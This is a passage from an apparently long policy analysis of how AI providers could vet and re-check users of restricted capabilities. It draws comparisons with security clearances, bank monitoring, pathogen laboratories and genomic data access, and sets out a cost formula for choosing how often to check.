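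The GDPR also gives individuals a right to a copy of their personal data, and a ban does not remove that right. It could help the developer who lost years of chats, if the provider still had them and European law applied. The right would not cover everything a company had stored, since much of that is not personal data.

An approved organisation therefore probably depends on its contract for notice, reasons and an appeal. The gap is widest for users who have passed the most checks, because they are usually businesses and often use the model through their own software.

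### Reasons that help users and misusers

A wrongly banned user can correct the mistake more easily if they know the reason for the ban. If OpenAI had told the television researcher which activity it objected to, he could have sent proof that he owned the device. Instead it cited only "Cyber Abuse", which covers a very wide range of activity. Having to write down a reason can also help a reviewer notice that the evidence is weak.

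The case against giving reasons is that they teach misusers what to avoid. A user who learns that requests from a new country set off the alarm can disguise their location next time. Users can also publish what they are told, as the researcher did with OpenAI's email, so an explanation given to an honest user may reach many misusers.

Suppose a provider bans 100 users, 20 of them wrongly. If it gives no reasons for the bans, 5 of the 20 clear themselves. If it gives reasons, 15 do, but 10 of the 80 misusers also learn from the reasons how to return undetected. Giving reasons therefore clears 10 more honest users and lets 10 more misusers back in, which causes net harm if an undetected misuser does more harm than a wrongful ban.

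If strict identity checks let only 1 of the 80 misusers return, giving reasons would be worthwhile unless that one did more harm than ten wrongful bans. The argument for withholding reasons is therefore weaker in access programmes than on public chatbots, where anyone can open another account. It is weaker still when access ended because of a new ownership rule or a lapsed security setting, since explaining that reveals nothing about how the provider detects misuse.

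The provider could tell the testing firm that it suspended access because of attempts to enter a particular company's network on 3 March, and ask to see that company's permission. It would not need to say whether a classifier, a complaint or an unusual login had raised the alarm. The firm could then answer the accusation, and an attacker would learn little except that someone had noticed the attack. Even that could harm an ongoing investigation, so the provider might delay the explanation for a fixed time.

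Some evidence, such as a tip from an intelligence agency, will be too sensitive to show the user. In a 2025 case about automated credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much of it the person being assessed may see. An access programme could copy this by giving an independent reviewer the full evidence and the power to overturn the ban. The reviewer would need enough technical skill to judge the evidence and no financial stake in the provider's decision.

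## What do other fields show about repeated checks?

AI access programmes are too new to show how well repeated checks work over many years. Four US systems have a longer record of approving people or organisations for something sensitive and then dealing with any changes that follow.

| System | What starts a new check | Fixed interval | Material already handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | An alert from automated record checks, or a report | New questionnaire every five years for contractors | The holder must return documents and keep their contents secret |
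| Bank accounts | Unusual transactions or doubts about the customer's details | None | The bank usually can't recover money it has sent |
| Pathogen laboratories | A planned change of owner, staff or work | Registration lasts up to three years | The laboratory must secure the pathogens and follow government instructions |
| Genomic data | A new use or a move to another institution | One year | The user must destroy all copies, with a narrow exception |

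### Security clearances

A US security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. According to the Department of War, investigators used to repeat the background check every five years for people with a top secret clearance and every ten years for those with a secret clearance. If police arrested a clearance holder a month after a check, the government might not find out for years unless somebody reported it.

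Continuous vetting has now replaced those reinvestigations. It automatically searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records for new entries. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reported that roughly four million clearance holders were enrolled. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, the official account of the reform, shows that 78 per cent of everyone the government vets, including people in less sensitive posts, had been enrolled by mid-2026. At the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

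In May 2026, DCSA (2026) told contractors that their cleared staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Staff must also report certain events themselves, such as some foreign contacts, which may not appear in any database.

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier for high-risk positions, which include those with top secret access, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk positions, which include those with secret access. If problems arise at random times between checks, the average wait for the next check is half the interval, or 2.5 years on a five-year cycle and 5 years on a ten-year cycle. That is close to DCSA's first figure but two years short of its second. Overdue reinvestigations could account for some of the difference, but the Performance Accountability Council does not explain how DCSA reached its estimate.

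The gain can be large in an individual case. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder over an incident the day before. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter, or about 4.5 a year. Such an alert is new information for someone to review, not proof of wrongdoing (Jones, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*). In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), Czyz (2026) reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 between April and June 2025. Jones estimates from an official chart that new alerts later peaked near 125,000 a quarter and then fell to about 50,000.

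Investigators have struggled to keep up with the alerts. The number of alert cases awaiting investigation at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions. The Department of Homeland Security reported handling more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, 92 per cent of them low-risk and 2 per cent high-risk. That is several times the government-wide total, so the agencies are presumably counting different things.

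Checking more often shortened the detection delay, but it can lengthen the decision delay if the number of reviewers does not grow with the number of alerts.

These figures measure activity and speed, not harm prevented. An alert about a debt may or may not have stopped someone from selling secrets. In August 2024, Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* counted ten people with top secret clearances who had been arrested or convicted for espionage since 2023. It was unclear whether continuous vetting had flagged any of them. Some of the official statistics are also poor. GAO found that more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed from fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

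The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires officials to remind people who lose a clearance that they must return classified documents and never disclose what they have seen. The threat of prosecution makes this reminder stronger than an AI provider's request to delete saved answers, but neither can erase what a person remembers.

Continuous vetting differs from reassessing AI users mainly in the evidence available. Vetting looks mostly at a person's life outside work, where an arrest or a large debt is an indirect sign of risk. An AI provider knows little about its users' lives but can often see what they do with the model. It would be more likely to detect an employee of the security-testing firm using the model to test a stranger's network than to learn of the employee's gambling debts, which a clearance check might reveal.

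### Banks

US banks must keep assessing customers after opening their accounts, under a current rule from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that combats money laundering. For company customers, the bank must verify the company's identity, identify and verify its real owners, understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile, and monitor the account for suspicious transactions while updating its records according to risk (DLA Piper, 2026).

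The third requirement resembles recording a declared use. A bank that knows a customer runs a bakery can notice that large daily transfers abroad don't fit that business.

FinCEN sets no fixed schedule for updating customer records. Its guidance, which it reissued in May 2026 according to Compliance Alliance (2026), leaves the timing to each bank's assessment of risk. A bank might review a money-transfer business every year and a bakery only when something changes.

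In February 2026, FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners every time it opened an account. Banks now have to do so only when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions* explains that in some cases the bank can rely on its existing records if the customer confirms, even verbally, that they are still accurate. That saves honest customers time, but a customer could hide a new owner by falsely confirming the old records.

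ABA Banking Journal reported that the duty to monitor transactions did not change. In April 2026, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) proposed a broader reform that would keep ongoing due diligence. Under the proposal, FinCEN would distinguish a badly designed programme from a well-designed one that a bank runs badly.

Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. That number doesn't measure how much crime the reports prevent. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, gives some idea of how many reports are useful. The 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or 4 per cent of the alerts. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to further inquiries from law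 enforcement. At those rates, about one alert in 600 would lead to an inquiry.

The institute's members would benefit from lighter rules, and its measure misses some uses of the reports because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The ratio is therefore a poor estimate of the reports' value, but it shows how much review work a monitoring duty can create.

Monitoring can also lead banks to drop whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. Congress's auditors surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that about 80 per cent had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those closures were probably justified, so the survey does not show how many honest customers lost accounts. In a 2023 strategy, the Treasury found that de-risking particularly affected small money-transfer businesses, charities working in dangerous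 places and some foreign banks, and that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions.

Repeated checks can cause this. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 a year from each small money-transfer business, and a review costs $300. With annual reviews, the bank makes $700 per customer, but with quarterly reviews it loses $200. It could then close all the accounts without suspecting any of the customers. An AI provider could likewise cut off small laboratories or testing firms if reviewing them cost more than they paid.

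Once a bank has sent a customer's money abroad, it usually can't get it back. It can close the account and report what it saw, but it isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report. The main difference from AI access is that many banks report to one authority, such as FinCEN in the United States, which can combine their information. FinCEN may therefore still be able to spot a money launderer who divides transactions among three banks, whereas if a user divides a harmful project among three AI providers, each may see only its own part.

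### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

US laboratories must register with the government to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services, set out the rules for agents that threaten people. The Department of Agriculture issued matching rules for agents that threaten animals and plants.

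A registration lasts for at most three years. The people who handle the pathogens also need individual approval, which includes a security check and also lasts for at most three years. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must assess its staff's suitability for as long as they have access and give them a way to report concerns about themselves or colleagues.

Laboratories need approval in advance for many changes. They must apply to amend their registration before they change owners, replace the official responsible for compliance or start different work with the pathogens. OpenAI's biology terms are weaker and only require customers to report when information in the application is no longer accurate. Under a rule like the one for laboratories, the testing firm would need permission before its first client test, and a buyer would know that the firm's access depended on a new approval.

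The government can also revoke or suspend a registration if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the laboratory's owner of certain terrorism offences, even without a conviction. This fits the earlier formula, which requires less evidence when the possible harm is very large.

A laboratory that loses its registration to work with listed pathogens and toxins must stop using them immediately, secure them against theft, loss or release, and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them, which might mean destroying them or transferring them to another registered laboratory. A laboratory can end its registration voluntarily only if it no longer possesses or uses any of them. The duties therefore last as long as the laboratory has the material. This is a stronger arrangement than ending an AI model user's approval and hoping that the user deletes what they saved.

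The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces these rules, conducted 196 inspections in 2024. It reported that laboratories were compliant overall and that none of the few incidents posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. These findings are better evidence than the number of inspections because they concern outcomes. But the program is assessing laboratories that it oversees, and serious incidents are too rare for one good year to prove much. The findings also don't show how much renewing approvals contributed, compared with locks, training and the initial checks.

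Inspectors can also miss a persistent fault. In 2015, the US military discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax samples for more than a decade while its staff believed they were dead. The site's purpose had not changed, and renewing its approval did not reveal that its method of killing the bacteria was unreliable.

The main difference from AI access is that pathogens are physical, so an inspector can visit the laboratory, open the freezer and compare the vials with the inventory. A match doesn't prove that nothing was taken, because someone could remove a few cells and grow more, but saved AI answers are even harder to account for.

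### Controlled genomic data

Access to human genetic data is the closest of the four to an AI access programme, because approval depends on both the user and a declared use. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds data from many studies in a database called dbGaP. Researchers apply with their institution and describe their project in a paragraph or two. They may use the data only for that project, and must request an amendment if the project changes or submit a new request for a different use.

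Approval lasts one year. Before it expires, the researcher must renew or close the project and report how they used the data, any results and any violations. A researcher who wants to renew also describes future plans. NIH publishes each approved researcher's name, institution and stated purpose, so colleagues can notice if the research doesn't match that purpose. An AI provider could not easily publish the testing firm's declaration if it named clients or systems, but might publish declarations from academic users.

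Researchers must close the project before moving to another institution, and their new employer has to support a new request. They must also report security incidents and other violations within 24 hours. NIH can suspend or end access at any time.

When a project ends, the researcher and institution must destroy every copy of the data, including copies in the cloud and data derived from the original. They may keep the minimum needed to meet legal, journal or institutional requirements, but it must be encrypted and used only to support the results of the approved research. They need new approval to use it to answer a new question. A similar exception could help AI users who need to keep evidence of past work after losing access.

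By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1 per cent, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. In seven of the cases described in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), a researcher did work that the approved request did not cover. NIH suspended five of these researchers for three months and two for six months, after which they could apply again. A temporary suspension rather than a permanent ban makes sense if the researcher did not intend harm.

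Many of the other cases were mistakes by NIH or by the people who had submitted data. In one, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In another, the data included a participant who had withdrawn from the study, and NIH asked 49 approved users to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them. NIH says it confirmed that they did, but doesn't explain how in its summary.

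The low violation rate covers only violations that NIH found. If NIH found one in ten of them, the true rate would be about 0.9 per cent. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) found that NIH had learned of later violations, between July 2018 and May 2024, from annual progress updates, researchers' own reports and whistleblowers. But NIH did not proactively audit specific security measures such as encryption, so GAO concluded that NIH might be missing violations that researchers don't report. Neither the violation count nor GAO's report shows how much harm the yearly renewals prevented.

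Changes to the rules can also interrupt honest research. Wake Forest CTSI told researchers in *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) that their institution had to pause access to dbGaP and similar databases while it met new NIH security standards, which included 110 complex controls. Further changes may follow. From December 2025 to March 2026, NIH sought comments on a draft replacement for its access policy (NIH, *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, 2026).

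The main difference from AI access is that NIH often gives researchers a copy of the data and can't see what they do with it, so it relies heavily on their annual reports. A provider that hosts a model and keeps records could compare a user's annual statement with what the user asked the model to do. With a zero-retention customer, the provider would depend on the user's word nearly as much as NIH does.

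## When is one check enough, and how often should checks recur?

In the United States, researchers renew their access to controlled genomic data every year, and contractor employees with security clearances submit a new questionnaire every five years. An AI provider can choose its own interval by weighing the burden of checking its users against the harm that could result from learning too late that one of them has changed.

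### A formula for the interval

Let c be the cost of one check, r the share of suitable users who become unsuitable each year, and h the harm an unsuitable user does in a year if the provider doesn't notice. A provider that checks every T years spends c/T a year on each user. A user can change at any point between two checks, so on average half the interval passes before the provider finds out. The expected harm is therefore rhT/2 a year, and the total yearly cost for each user is about

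c/T + rhT/2.

Checking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (rh)).

Suppose a check costs $50, 2 per cent of users become unsuitable each year, and each unsuitable user does $100,000 of harm a year until detected. The best interval between checks is √(100 / 2,000), or 0.22 years, about 82 days. Checks and expected harm then cost a total of $447 a year for each user, compared with about $2,630 for weekly checks and $1,050 for yearly ones.

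If undetected misuse does only $100 of harm a year, the best interval between checks is about seven years, so one check at the start is enough for a three-year contract. Without a second check, the expected harm over those three years is $9 (0.02 × 100 × 3² / 2), much less than the $50 cost of a check.

Engineers have the same problem with equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects it. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes a model with a cost for each inspection and for each unit of time between a failure and its discovery. When the failure rate is constant, the model's approximate solution is the formula above. The solution also allows the rate to change, so if a takeover made the security-testing firm four times as likely to become unsuitable, the provider should check it twice as often.

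A provider has to guess most of these inputs, but rough guesses are often good enough. Checking twice or half as often as is best raises the total cost by only 25 per cent, and the provider would have to misjudge the harm by a factor of four to be that far off. If it has no idea how often users change, it could use the worst-case schedule that *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives.

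### Checks that make mistakes

The $50 covers the reviewer's time but not the cost of wrongly restricting a suitable user. If this happens in 1 check in 100 and costs the user $10,000 each time, it adds an average of $100 per check. The best interval then rises from 82 days to about 141.

Checks should be more frequent if they can miss misuse. In Kaio and Osaki's model, a check that misses half of all failures should take place about 1.7 times as often as a perfect one, which would shorten the interval between checks from 82 days to 47. This assumes that the checks' errors are independent, but a forged document that fools a reviewer in March will probably fool the same reviewer in June.

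Kaio and Osaki also find that when inspections can both miss failures and raise false alarms, the wait before the first inspection should be longer than the waits between later ones. In one example with a 10 per cent chance of each error, the first inspection comes after 20 units of time and the rest follow every 7.7 units. Their equipment is certain to be working at the start, whereas an imperfect inspection always leaves some doubt. A provider could follow the same pattern if its entry check were much more thorough than its later ones.

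### Harm from a single act

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, as it might if the testing firm spent months probing strangers' networks. It does not work for a user who needs the model for a single catastrophic act. If the harm happens as soon as the user becomes unsuitable, no later check can prevent it.

Suppose instead that the user needs ten days to prepare the act. Only a check during those ten days can prevent the harm, so checks every 82 days would stop about 12 per cent of such acts. The chance that a given check catches a given user preparing the act is about 0.055 per cent (2 per cent × 10/365), so a $50 check is worthwhile only if the act would do more than about $91,000 of harm. If it would, the provider should check every ten days, which would catch every case if the checks were perfect. Otherwise, repeated checks are not worth their cost at any interval.

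Nuclear inspectors also consider how quickly someone could complete the harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes diverting nuclear material in small amounts over time from taking enough for a weapon at once. One set of its criteria bases the timing of detection on how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay that still lets inspectors meet their objectives.

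An AI provider could estimate a critical time for each restricted capability. If a user could cause a disaster within an hour of getting an answer, no schedule for reviewing users would be fast enough, so the provider would have to check each request before answering it or withhold the capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing a level of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules.

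### Users who can predict the next check

*Imperfect Inspection Games* points out that models of equipment failure usually treat the chance of failure as known, so the inspector has a simple optimisation problem to solve. But people, unlike machines, can time their misconduct to avoid an inspector. A dishonest employee who knows the date of the next check could misuse the AI model the day after the previous check and hide the evidence in time.

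In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study an employer who uses inspections to keep a worker from shirking. Inspections at fixed intervals are best if the work mainly brings a success closer, as it does for an entrepreneur developing a product. Random inspections are best if the work mainly prevents a disaster, as it does for a bank managing its risks. A worker who neglects this second kind of work expects a disaster to end the job early, and so worries less about distant inspections. With random timing, an inspection could always come soon.

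A provider mostly relies on the users of a dangerous model to avoid disasters, so this result favours random checks. However, Ball and Knoepfle find that if inspections are imprecise enough, fixed intervals are best even for preventing disasters, because a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to reveal anything new. If inspections are fairly precise but imperfect, the best schedule has a period without inspections after each one, and then the next could come at any moment.

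Random checks also take longer to find users who change without trying to avoid detection. If completely random checks are 82 days apart on average, the average wait between a change and the next check is 82 days, compared with 41 days for checks at fixed 82-day intervals. The best random schedule in the example has an average gap of 58 days and costs $632 a year for each user, 41 per cent more than the best fixed schedule.

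Whether users know how many checks are left also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent who counts them. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the opponent obeys the rules as long as some visits remain. A provider that promised no more than two reviews a year would lose that deterrent after the second.

### Five ways to vet users

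A provider can check users once, at intervals, after particular events, or continuously. It can also limit access to a single task, such as finding and fixing flaws in one piece of software, and require a new approval for the next task.

The table uses the same invented figures as before and assumes a three-year contract and perfect checks that cost $50 each. It leaves out the harm from wrongful restrictions and lost privacy.

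| Design | Further assumptions | Yearly cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| One-time vetting | Nothing reveals a change before the contract ends | $3,017 |
| Periodic vetting | One check every 82 days | $447 |
| Event-triggered vetting | Every change causes an alert after 30 days on average, and each user needs one extra review a year | $231 |
| Continuous vetting | The provider finds misuse after 3 days on average, and monitoring costs $100 a year | $133 |
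| Task-limited access | Two 30-day tasks a year, with a check before each | $114 |

One-time vetting looks bad here because undetected misuse does $100,000 of harm a year. If the harm were $100 a year, one-time vetting would cost about $20 a year and be the cheapest design in the table. It is also the easiest design for users, who hand over their documents once and can then plan around their access. But it relies on the provider's estimate of harm staying roughly right for the whole contract, and a new model could make that estimate badly wrong unless the approval covers only named models.

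Periodic vetting can find changes that leave no sign in a user's requests, such as the resignation of the testing firm's certified staff. It also works for customers with zero data retention, because it doesn't depend on stored conversations. The main objection is that most checks find nothing. In the example, only about 1 check in 224 would find an unsuitable user, so reviewers might stop looking carefully. A provider could keep most renewal checks short and choose a few at random for a full investigation.

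Event-triggered vetting avoids most of that wasted work, but it depends on the provider learning about the event. If one in five changes triggered no alert, the yearly cost in the table would rise from $231 to about $798, more than periodic vetting costs.

Some providers may want to combine periodic checks with alerts. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models equipment whose failures are found either by inspection or through later symptoms. Alerts about an AI user are a kind of symptom. If every change eventually causes an alert, after an exponentially distributed delay, periodic checks are worth adding in the example only when the average delay exceeds about 58 days. The provider would still need to ask about changes that may never cause an alert, such as a quiet sale of the firm.

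Of the first four designs, only continuous vetting could stop an attack that takes hours or days. But it mostly monitors behaviour, so it can miss a change of ownership if the staff carry on the same work. Unless the provider automates its milder responses, continuous vetting can also produce more alerts than people can review, as it has for banks and clearance investigators.

Task-limited access works well for users who need a dangerous capability only occasionally, because nobody can misuse an approval that has already ended. It also gives the provider a specific declared use to compare with the user's requests. The saving disappears for users who need the capability all year, because twelve 30-day tasks would cost $681, about the same as monthly checks.

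A more serious objection is that some defenders can't describe their work in advance. A hospital under attack can't wait a week for approval, and a researcher looking for unknown flaws may not know which program to examine next. The provider could check such organisations beforehand, let them start a task immediately and review it soon afterwards. This would give someone misusing the model some time to act, so it would suit defensive work better than writing exploits.

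### Privacy and reliability

Continuous vetting usually intrudes on privacy the most. A security testing firm's prompts may describe unrepaired flaws in its clients' systems, so anyone who stole the provider's records could learn how to attack all of those clients. The provider can reduce this risk by storing only its conclusions or letting customers keep the records, but then it has less evidence for investigations. Competition could also weaken monitoring, because a provider that monitors less may attract both customers who value confidentiality and people who want to misuse its models unnoticed.

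Periodic checks can also create privacy risks. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* covers the possibility that inspectors leave a working safety system in a bad state. An access check could also cause harm if the provider collected new passport copies each time and someone stole them. A provider can reduce this risk by asking users to confirm existing details and requesting documents only when something has changed.

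Businesses also need to know that their access will last. If each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly restricting a suitable user, a user checked every 82 days has about a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly restricted at least once in a year. With weekly checks, the chance is about 41 per cent. A company that sells a product built on the model might reasonably prefer a provider that checks less often.

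Late or incomplete renewals are part of the problem. Ending access automatically on the renewal date can stop a firm's work because of a missing form, but continuing access until the provider has a reason to end it can let a misuser gain time by delaying. A compromise would be to continue ordinary access and defensive work during a late renewal but suspend the most dangerous capability after a short grace period.

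### Small and foreign users

The calculation behind the 82-day interval leaves out the time users spend on each check. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user, but proving what an organisation does takes longer. Suppose each renewal takes the testing firm ten hours of staff time, worth $800. Adding the reviewer's $50 and the $100 for wrongful restrictions brings the cost of a check to $950, which raises the best interval to about 356 days. A provider that counts only its own costs will therefore check too often.

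This burden is heaviest for small firms. If both fill in the same forms, the $800 comes to about $27 per employee at the thirty-person testing firm, but 27 cents at a firm with 3,000 employees. Large organisations may also find it easier to get access in the first place. Axios reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also raised the possibility that firms with access would build products that others couldn't match.

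Approving large organisations first can make sense, since a flaw in widely used software can harm millions of people. But schools, clinics and water companies are often targets too, and may have nobody to complete a long application. They could instead get help from an approved security company that uses the model on their behalf. That company would be the provider's user, so the provider could help protect many small organisations with one check.

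For researchers whose countries don't issue the necessary certificates, Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval in the meantime. Manual approval costs more per check, so under the formula the provider should repeat it less often for the same risk.

Better vetting would not protect foreign users from a government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. RUSI asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and what users can do if they are denied access. Published criteria would at least let applicants see whether a provider was treating foreign users differently because of evidence, legal requirements or its own preference. The provider could still keep secret how it detects false proof, to avoid helping people who want to misuse the model.

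### Models that no provider can withdraw

Users who find the checks too burdensome, or fear losing access, can turn to models they run themselves. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026) reports growing interest in such models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Yash Patel, the head of Applied Compute, said that in the previous month he had heard more from companies that didn't want to depend on a single supplier than in the whole year before.

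The alternatives are improving. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters but can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Governments are also looking for alternatives. RUSI says that a British industry coalition plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a downloadable Chinese model.

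The best argument against strict repeated checks is that they may drive misusers away first, because misusers have the most to fear from a check. The provider would then spend its money checking mostly honest users. Some honest users would leave as well and lose the protection of the provider's safeguards.

The reply is that a misuser who moves to a weaker model can do less. RUSI says some downloadable models are close to the best closed ones on cybersecurity tests, but that closed models still had an advantage in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit flaws. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that the availability of weaker systems is no reason to make the most capable ones downloadable, and that access to the most capable ones should be identity-checked, logged and revocable.

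Downloadable models still affect how often a provider should check, because h excludes harm that a misuser could do just as easily with another model. If a new downloadable model reduced h from $100,000 to $10,000 a year, the best interval in the original example would rise from 82 days to about 258. A more capable model from the provider could shorten the interval again. The provider should recalculate it after each major release, whether its own or a competitor's.
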